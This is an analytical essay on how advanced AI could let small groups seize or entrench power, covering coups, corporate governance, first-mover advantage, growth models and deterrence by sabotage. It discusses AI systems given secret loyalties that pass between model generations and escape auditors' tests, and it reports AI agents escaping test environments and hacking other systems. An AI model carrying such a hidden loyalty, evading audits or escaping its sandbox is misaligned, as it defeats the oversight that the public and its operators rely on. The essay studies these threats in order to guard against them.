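Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the human check by giving leaders a workforce that always obeys. They describe two ways this could happen.

AI systems with singular loyalty openly follow one person or a small group. In one scenario, a popular president orders that AI systems throughout the government put presidential instructions first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, and AI replaces them. Strikes and civil disobedience then have less effect, because the government no longer depends on the protesters. The president could eventually replace loyal supporters with AI too.

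In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after dissatisfaction spread through society. The soldiers had the weapons but couldn't make the country function without everyone else's cooperation. A government with enough capable AI might not need that cooperation.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but works for someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to give an AI system such a loyalty. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and might reach a government or army years later. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because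 it took a lot of technical work. They expect automated research to make this easier, although detection methods will also improve.

An AI system's open loyalty needs many people to accept it at the start, including lawmakers, judges and the officials who buy the systems, but few once it is in place. A secret loyalty might need only a handful of people throughout, but it has to go undetected in every test that auditors and customers run.

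Davidson's point that a small loyal part of an army can be enough for a coup also applies to military AI, so a plotter wouldn't need the loyalty of every system. A military AI that stayed neutral when people disagreed about who is legally in charge would behave like the soldiers in Singh's cases who let a coup happen, even though designers might think neutrality the safest choice.

All this assumes AI much more capable than what existed in 2025, and most of it assumes that governments and armies have put such AI in charge of important work. A fully automated coup would also require robots that can replace soldiers.

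### Models that refuse

One reply is that developers can train AI to refuse, as a good soldier or official would. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to follow the law and to refuse any request to get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty.

Anthropic has published a rule of this kind in the constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and that it wants Claude's refusal to help to act as a similar check. The rule applies even if Anthropic makes the request. But the constitution covers the company's mainstream models, and Anthropic said some specialised models don't fully fit it.

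Suppose a plot needs 100 employees, and each has a 90 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 38,000. But copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so a plotter who gets one copy to comply may well get all 100 to comply.

It can also be hard for a model to recognise what it is helping with. Finding a flaw in a computer system is the first step towards both repairing and attacking the system, and much of what people do to gain political power is legal. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to record how staff use AI and to look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

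The most serious limit of refusal training is that an executive could order a version of the model without safeguards. Refusal training therefore protects well against customers and junior employees, but much less well against the people who control the training. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. They still think safeguards would help, because some leaders might only try to seize power if an easy opportunity arose, and because removing an established rule gives other people a reason to object.

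### People who could still intervene

At the end of 2026, an executive who wanted to misuse a private model would still have to get past colleagues. People still do most of the high-level planning in OpenAI's research, and engineers and security staff can notice missing safeguards or unexplained chip use. Their oversight is valuable now, but it will weaken as companies automate their work.

Companies can also divide control of computing power, so that no single executive can assign a large share of it in secret. Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading such decisions among several people and telling outsiders how a company uses its compute. Suppliers also have some power, since Anthropic gets much of its computing capacity from other companies. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the suppliers' contracts cover what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, but found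 no sign that suppliers had used those terms to pressure the company. A supplier could cut off a company that openly defied the government, but it would be less likely to discover a secret project, because a busy chip looks much the same whatever it is working on.

Outside the company, people still hold the weapons, run the courts and operate the power stations that data centres need. By Singh's reasoning, American soldiers' confidence that other soldiers will obey the law is a strong defence. But people can only resist a plot they recognise. They may obey an order that looks legal, or stay out of the way because they think everyone else will.

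Hagen quotes Dentith's point that a person can take part in a conspiracy without knowing it exists. The outside laboratories that made and tested Claude's protein designs needed to know what to make, but not the customer's wider plans. So even if an AI can't do all the physical work, the people who do it for a plotter may not be accomplices who could expose the plot.

### Who controls Anthropic

A company's owners and directors can also check its executives, by dismissing them. Anthropic described its arrangements in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its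 votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' share doesn't let them elect the whole board. Zinner explains that the general shareholder vote elects three of the seven directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The Trust's special share exists only to elect directors and gives its members no right to Anthropic's profits. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Four of the Trust's five places were filled in October. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

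The Trust may be less independent than its board majority suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Mowshowitz also describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Formal control of Anthropic therefore rests with at most 18 people: seven founders, four trustees and seven directors, some of whom have more than one role. That is better than control by one person, but 18 is few compared with the workforce whose cooperation the company needs today. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes.

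These rules determine who can dismiss a chief executive, but they don't control who uses an unreleased model on a particular day. Directors and trustees can only act on misuse they know about, so they depend on employees or monitoring systems to detect it. If AI replaced most of the employees, the board would keep its legal powers but lose many of the people who could warn it.

### How many people each task still needs

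The number of accomplices an insider needs depends on the task. The table gives rough estimates for late 2026, based on the cases above and in earlier sections. It separates people who must knowingly take part from those who could stop the attempt if they noticed it.

| Task | People who must knowingly take part | People who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws or trading on private forecasts | One person with access to the model | Staff who review how others use it |
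| Running a large secret project on the company's chips | About ten, mainly to direct and check the work | Engineers and managers who track computing power |
| Giving a widely used model a secret loyalty | Probably a small technical team | Colleagues, auditors and customers who test it |
| Seizing a government by force | At least ten to sixty soldiers, going by the smallest past coups, and probably far more in a rich democracy | The rest of the army, the courts and the public |
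| Governing a country afterwards | Thousands of officials and police | The same people, and the workers who keep the economy running |

AI has already reduced the first number to one, as the attack on the HAWK signature scheme showed. The second and third will probably fall next, because they depend on work that AI companies are trying to automate anyway. The last two will stay high until governments let AI control weapons and do the work of officials. Governments will have to make many of those decisions in public, while soldiers and officials can still object.

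## Turning a temporary lead into a lasting position

A temporary lead can be converted into assets, offices or control that outlast it. For example, someone who learns tomorrow's share prices today loses that advantage within a day but keeps the money made by trading on it. Conversion is the main reason a lead of a few months could still matter decades later. The United States converted little of its four-year atomic monopoly into lasting control, which is partly why the monopoly now looks unimportant.

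An AI insider could try to buy up computing power and talent, win favourable rules, build physical industry, claim resources that nobody owns or take government office. The success of each attempt depends on whether the insider can finish before followers have similar AI, and on whether anyone can take the gain away afterwards.

### What usually happens to pioneers

Business researchers have long asked whether the first firm in a market keeps its position. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used old articles and books to identify the first firms in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had relied on surviving firms' own accounts, and so left out pioneers that had disappeared. In the 36 categories with enough information, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, only 11 percent still led the market, and pioneers averaged a 10 percent market share. In categories that began after the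 Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

The firms that led once a market started to grow quickly did much better than the pioneers. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53 percent of them still led. Golder and Tellis credit these firms' willingness to commit large resources. But part of the difference comes from how the firms were selected, because they had already beaten their competitors by the time Golder and Tellis counted them.

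Market share is also an imperfect measure of conversion. Golder and Tellis point out that some pioneers may have earned a good return before they failed. Owners who took out a fortune in that time did convert their firm's lead. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, a 2003 study found that being first lowered long-term profits on average.

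Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, identified three ways a pioneer can protect itself: technological leadership, control of scarce assets, and customer switching costs. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010) adds network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. An AI leader could try to build all four.

| Barrier | How an AI leader could build it | Main weakness |
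|---|---|---|
| Technology that rivals can't copy | Keep its best models and methods private | Fast progress gives rivals more chances to overtake |
| Scarce resources | Sign early contracts for chips and electricity | Seldom gives a large advantage in practice |
| Switching costs | Persuade customers and public agencies to build their work around its models | A much better rival model can justify the cost of moving |
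| Network effects | Make its products a standard that others have to work with | A model that only staff use has no network |

Fast technological change is bad for pioneers, and AI is changing very fast. UCLA Anderson Review describes European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks and lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. An AI leader might avoid this if its current model helps it build the next one. Without that help, its best chances of keeping its lead look like control of scarce resources and government customers that depend on it. But this research covers firms that compete for customers, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a pioneer can change the law or take over the government.

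### Computing power and talent

A company with a lead in software can use it to outbid rivals for chips, which stay useful after the lead is gone. If its software does twice as much useful work per chip as a rival's, it can pay up to twice as much for the same hardware.

No developer is close to controlling the supply of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. In one illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A lead of a few months would cover only a small part of that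 time.

Buying a lot of chips once isn't enough either. If a company bought half the world's AI compute and then stopped buying, while the total kept tripling every year, its share would fall to 17 percent after one year and 6 percent after two. The company also has to secure future supply, which it can do by signing contracts during a short lead.

AI companies already do this on an enormous scale. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a rush to meet unexpected demand for the company's products. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $800 billion in chip contracts when it filed to sell shares in October. Serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. In November, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators,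 FT reports* (Stan, 2026) described Anthropic taking over another firm's orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of generators, which presumably got it the machines sooner than placing new orders would have.

These contracts are less secure than ownership. A Chinese summary of The Information's findings, 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, notes that either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and that problems with sites, permits and grid connections could delay other projects. Rivals sign contracts too, and while Anthropic had secured at least 14.8 gigawatts in those 11 months, OpenAI planned to have 30 by 2030.

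OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, and Google and Meta develop competing models. A leader that rents from these companies could lose its supply when its contracts end, or even before.

Talent is quicker to buy but harder to keep, because researchers can leave for a competitor. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally courted top researchers for Meta's AI division and offered them enormous pay, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. Researchers also become less valuable as AI takes over their work, so a leader close to automating research would gain more from extra chips than from extra researchers.

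### Favourable rules and government dependence

If a company uses its temporary lead to help obtain a favorable law, the law can outlast the lead because opponents need a new majority to repeal it. For example, licensing rules that only the leader can meet could delay competitors that already have equally good models.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI and has months or years to defend it. The company lobbies the government, fights competition cases in court and tries to make officials rely on its services. It can then argue that any interference would damage the whole economy.

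This dependence is a form of switching cost. Suppose a tax authority needs two years to move its work to another company's AI. For two years after the first company loses its technical lead, a threat to withdraw its service would still be serious. But the company needs to win the contract and complete the installation before it loses the lead, and that might take longer than the lead lasts.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a faster method in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong. The leading company could persuade the government to combine all the country's computing power in one project to beat China, run by the company's own executives. The company would then control its rivals' chips without buying them. Kokotajlo thinks a company with a lead of three to six months might manage something like this, because politics can change very quickly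 in an emergency.

A government that can create such a project in months can also replace its managers in months. A supplier's influence has clear limits in any case. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the American government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 only days after its release.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson's essay is mainly about a country that becomes richer than all others combined without attacking anyone. Economies have typically doubled about every 30 years. A larger economy doesn't grow faster just because it is larger, so the ratio between two countries' economies stays constant if they grow at the same rate.

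He argues that AI and robots could change this. An economy can't manufacture human workers, but it could manufacture robots and the chips that run AI. More output would then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson represents the result with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and t is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output. When output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long.

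Suppose the follower starts with an output of 1 and grows at 3 percent, while the leader starts with 1.5. With the same k, the leader grows at 4.5 percent.

| Years | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader's output divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 22 | 2.9 | 150 | 51 |

The equation would give the leader infinite output shortly after year 22, so it applies only until physical limits slow growth. But the lead becomes large well before the equation reaches infinite output. Forethought calculates that an economy 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 percent. If both later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

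One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson's argument therefore works for a single country only if it produces more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would rise to about 73 percent.

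Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making computer chips, for example, takes machines and materials from many countries. Davidson replies that a leading country could separate from the world economy gradually, or accept a temporary loss of output. If output doubled every year, even a fall to a third of its earlier level would take less than two years to recover.

He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can then abandon the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

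Davidson finds the diffusion of technology to others the most convincing objection, because followers can copy what a leader has to discover. In the equation, a country's growth depends only on its own output. If technology spread so freely that growth depended on the whole world's output instead, all countries would grow at the same rate and the ratio between their outputs would never change.

A leader would also find it expensive to stop diffusion. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping foreign firms use them. Davidson imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that would make both countries richer.

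He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, extending the existing controls on chip exports. The bloc would include many competing governments and companies, so its success wouldn't by itself give power to a few insiders.

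Greater wealth might not allow a country to control others either. In the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating them. Davidson accepts that the essay should have addressed this, but replies that a country so far ahead might eventually develop technology that could disable its opponents' nuclear forces.

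Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that having twice a rival's output would mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure matches how long economies have historically taken to double, but the comparison is doubtful because an automated economy could double by building more of the same factories. That would give it more weapons, but not more advanced ones.

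### A company's race to build

An AI company is better coordinated than a country and can refuse trades that help its rivals, but it starts with almost no physical industry. Davidson supposes the company first gains a monopoly on advanced AI, which gives it nearly all the world's intellectual labour. Before a competitor catches up, it then has to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else owns.

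Forethought estimates that everyone else has about $400 trillion of physical capital, assuming that physical capital is worth four times annual world output of about $100 trillion. Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of capital and nine months to expand it. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to 2⁹, or 512, trillion dollars, which is more than everyone else has.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

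| Time to double | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson's own estimate for the period just after human-level AI is about a year. With that figure, the company ends up with $1.7 trillion, or 0.4 percent of what everyone else has. Much of the $400 trillion may be houses and roads, which do little to help build robots, but even if only a tenth of the total matters, the company would need more than five years to pass that tenth.

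Binder reaches a similar doubling time by a different method, using US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year. Binder commented on Davidson's essay, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

The first doubling would be much slower. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, because the world has few capable robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation would double in about four years.

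*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so a nine-month lead could end before the first new factory opened. Companies could convert American car plants in six to ten months, but the current supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. These estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

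Davidson later decided that the original calculation started counting the lead too early. A competitor might need to match the leader's AI after a software intelligence explosion, so the company would have much smarter AI and more time to experiment with robots. His most plausible version has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps falling. Monthly doubling for six months would produce only $16 trillion. To pass $400 trillion, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, though he is less confident than before.

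The company might also have to share its gains. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait a few months for another AI company to make a better one. Kokotajlo answers that the company could hire away ASML's staff and suppliers, or sabotage its AI competitors so that no better offer came. Davidson considers sabotage the strongest argument that the company could succeed, since it would give the company more time.

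A company that lost this race could still have industrial assets worth $1.7 trillion after its AI lead ended, unless a government confiscated them. Steady growth is worth more to a country with a lead of several years. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With a 15-week head start, production would be only about 22 percent higher.

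### Resources that nobody owns

Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody has claimed yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could collect the rest might increase its output about a billionfold.

Claiming space resources could make a temporary lead permanent, even if the leading country claimed no more than its share of world output. Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and produces 90 percent of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries catch up, and its share of output falls. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it still has them after the others catch up.

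Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources in space. Other countries might anticipate this and demand their share, or the first to arrive might get nearly everything. If arriving first brings no advantage, space can only preserve dominance that a country already has.

All this requires an enormous space industry, which no one could build during a lead of only months. An insider whose AI had made thousands of useful inventions could file for patents on them much sooner, even during a short lead. A patent typically lasts 20 years, but the owner has to publish how the invention works, courts can overturn the patent, and Lieberman notes that patents protect some industries much better than others. Patents would also be of little use to an insider who wanted to keep the research secret.

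### State office

People who control a state could block their competitors by restricting everyone else's access to advanced AI, seizing a rival company's chips or stopping it from releasing a model. A company without that power has to compete with its followers once it loses its lead.

State power would also help a leader stop its technology from spreading. Davidson suggests that a small group that took over the United States could use obedient AI in the government and economy to block the sales that spread its technology. The group would then have the coordination a country needs to outgrow the rest of the world.

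Plotters might seize office in days, as past coups show, but they would need much longer to stop depending on the officials, soldiers and workers who could undo the seizure. Binder compares automated states to oil states, whose rulers can ignore the people because they don't need their taxes. Binder estimates that full automation would take years, so the rulers would remain vulnerable for years after their AI lead had ended.

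An elected leader already in office has an easier task. A president with three years left in a term has about ten times as long as Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview, and can use lawful powers from the first day. The president could use that time to install the kind of loyal AI that Davidson and colleagues describe. Courts and legislators could still stop this, and voters could remove the president at the next election if it takes place and the votes are counted honestly.

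## Whether others would combine against the leader

Any way of making a lead last can fail if enough people act against the leader in time. A counter-coalition is a group of actors who combine to check a leader none could check alone. Political scientists have studied such groups mainly among states. They call it balancing when a state arms itself or finds allies against a stronger one, and bandwagoning when it joins the stronger one.

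States often don't balance against a leading power, or they start too late. If they always did, a large AI lead would partly defeat itself by provoking opposition.

### When states balance

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power, because a much stronger neighbour might become dangerous later, whatever it wants now. Stephen Walt replied in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend on how near a state is, how well it can attack and what others think it intends, as well as on its power. Both thought bandwagoning was rare. Randall Schweller disagreed in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), arguing that interests explain alliances better than either power or threat.

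The two main theories differ on whether a large lead in AI would by itself provoke opposition. Waltz's theory implies that it would, while Walt's implies that a developer or country could get far ahead without much opposition as long as it looked harmless. A company that lends its best model to the defenders of critical software seems less threatening than one that hides it, even if the two models are identical.

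The best evidence for balancing comes from Europe. Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" of modern history that states trying to dominate the others provoke a coalition and lose to it. But these coalitions were often slow and incomplete. Fiammenghi (2011) points out in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that Austria fought Napoleon almost alone in 1809, while many smaller states joined France out of fear or in the hope of gaining territory. France still lost in the end. Fiammenghi concludes that the number of states on each side matters less than whether the few that resist are strong enough to endanger the leader.

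*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over the past five centuries, states often combined against a dominant power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. At sea, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An AI company similarly wants customers, and many governments and firms gain from its success. Insiders who planned to misuse its technology could benefit from this goodwill toward the company until quite late in their plan.

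The record outside modern Europe supports the theory even less. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight case studies of older and non-European systems, including Assyria, Rome, India and China. They found that this evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. China's Warring States period, for example, ended when one state, Qin, conquered all its rivals. Ancient rulers had no satellites or telephones, so these cases may understate how quickly modern governments can respond.

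Fiammenghi tries to reconcile the conflicting evidence with a curve that relates a state's power to its chance of survival:

1. A weak state becomes safer as it gains power, because it attracts allies and deters enemies.
2. Past a certain threshold, its allies start to fear it and neutral states join its enemies, so more power makes it less safe. Germany was stronger in 1905 than under Bismarck in 1887, but less secure.
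3. Past a second threshold, no possible coalition could defeat it. The others give up and bandwagon, as they did with Rome.

Stuenkel (2015) reviews a similar claim by Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who argued that the United States had become so powerful that the usual constraints on a leading state had largely stopped working.

On this curve, a leader is in danger only between the two thresholds. Fiammenghi notes that balancing also fails if a state rises too fast for its opponents to organise. A leader whose AI improved very quickly might therefore pass the second threshold before a coalition formed.

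### What a coalition needs

This history suggests that a counter-coalition can succeed only if opponents see the leader's rise, believe that it threatens them, can combine their strength and have enough time to use it.

States often find it easier to recognise a threat than to respond to it. Germany announced its rearmament in 1935, yet Britain and France responded weakly for years. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller calls this underbalancing, which occurs when a state fails to recognise a danger, decides not to react, or responds in "paltry and imprudent ways". He attributes it to four domestic conditions: whether the elite agrees on the threat, whether the elite is united, whether society is united, and how vulnerable the government is. He concludes that fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance. A government whose parties disagree about whether AI is dangerous would fit that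 description.

Time matters more when the leader is growing quickly. Suppose a leader starts with a quarter of its opponents' combined strength and doubles its strength every two months, while theirs stays the same. It draws level after four months. If the opponents take three months to notice and two more to agree on a response, they are a month too late. Finding enough allies to double their strength would give them two extra months, as would noticing two months earlier. This fits Sytsma's finding that early action matters more than strong action when technology reinforces itself.

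### A company and its own government

The first serious opponent of an ambitious AI company would normally be its own government. Without needing allies, the government can regulate the company, restrict its customers, cut off its chips and electricity, or take it over. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson writes that the government would have a strong reason to intervene against a company trying to outgrow the world, because the company could convert its industry into military power.

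In June 2026, the American government showed how fast it could act. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

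The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's worries.

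By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026) in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. They also reported that OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of a new model. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review. MLex reports that Anthropic then planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually.

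This is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading developer's sales within days, without waiting for allies. It is much weaker evidence that a government would notice a private misuse of AI, because Fable 5 was on public sale and people outside Anthropic could test it and report what they found. The order also did little to restrict insiders, since its terms let Anthropic's American employees keep using models that customers had lost. For part of June, the intervention therefore widened the gap between some insiders and the public, and it gave officials a say in who could close it.

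Taking over a company is a bigger step, and courts may reverse it. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company that won such a case would get its computers back too, but officials might have kept a copy of its models.

Foreign regulators have less power over an American company. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a developer or restrict its access to the European market, which would hurt a company that needs European customers. It has much less influence over what staff in California do with a model the company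 never sells. The Commission was also responding to problems the companies had revealed, so the plan is little evidence of how it would find a hidden one.

The leading companies have also proposed restraints on themselves. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training by six weeks and pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

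The companies made both announcements voluntarily, so neither is an example of balancing. But an agreed limit could help a later coalition. Opponents often disagree about how much power is too much, and a published limit would give them a definite point at which to act, provided someone outside the company could check whether it had passed that point. If research continues during a pause in releases, however, staff have their newest models to themselves for longer.

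### States and the threat of sabotage

No higher government can regulate the United States or China, so any check on a leading state has to come from other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, a rival would disrupt the project before it succeeded. The rival might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to start such a project.

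Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A rival would have reason to strike whether or not the leading state could control its AI, because a state with control might dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled AI might endanger them all. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

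This kind of deterrence needs only one capable rival, so its main advantage over an ordinary coalition is that states don't have to agree on a joint response. But the rival has to know what the leading state is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

Intelligence services have an easier job under nuclear deterrence, because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a training run for a dangerous model looks much like one for a commercial product. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack an ordinary company if it acts on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a manageable technical problem, but they class watching rival projects and deciding when to escalate as "wicked problems", which have no clear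 solution. To make deterrence more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see more of what happens inside them.

States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three examples: Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but North Korea did. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a determined state, which might be enough if the saboteur only needs time to catch up.

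*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that favours cooperation between states, makes two criticisms of deterrence by sabotage. The first is that any sabotage could start a wider military conflict. The second is that AI might improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which the paper warns would be dangerously unstable. The leader might not believe that threat, since few governments would want to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed country because of a computer program. The second criticism is strongest when the leader has much better AI than its rivals, which is also when the rivals would need deterrence most.

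MAIM works better against a state's bid for dominance than against a few insiders' misuse of AI. Foreign observers can see a huge data centre being built, but they can't easily tell what a handful of people are asking a finished model to do. Once a model is trained, destroying the data centre that trained it doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere, though the insiders would still need chips to run them. A threat against the whole country also may not deter people who mainly want to take it over.

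### How large a winning bloc has to be

Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that a trading bloc with more than half of world output could eventually outgrow the rest of the world. He points out that the United States and its allies together already exceed half. The same countries could therefore form the leader's bloc or deny it a majority.

A bloc with a small majority of world output pulls ahead of the other very slowly. The growth equation from Davidson's essay illustrates this when applied to two blocs with 51 and 49 percent of world output, with the smaller one starting at 3 percent growth.

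| Years | Larger bloc's output divided by smaller bloc's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.65 |
| 32 | 51 |

At the start, the smaller bloc could take the majority by persuading members with just over 1 percent of world output to change sides. After 20 years it would still need less than 3 percent, but after 30 it would need about 12 percent. A leader with a bare majority would therefore have to keep its partners from changing sides for decades. If the larger bloc instead started with 60 percent of output, it would be six times as rich as the smaller one after 20 years, so its opponents would have to act much sooner.

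Output may also be the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times China's computing power, a much larger advantage than it has in output. A coalition with three quarters of the world's factories but few AI chips might grow more slowly than the equation predicts.

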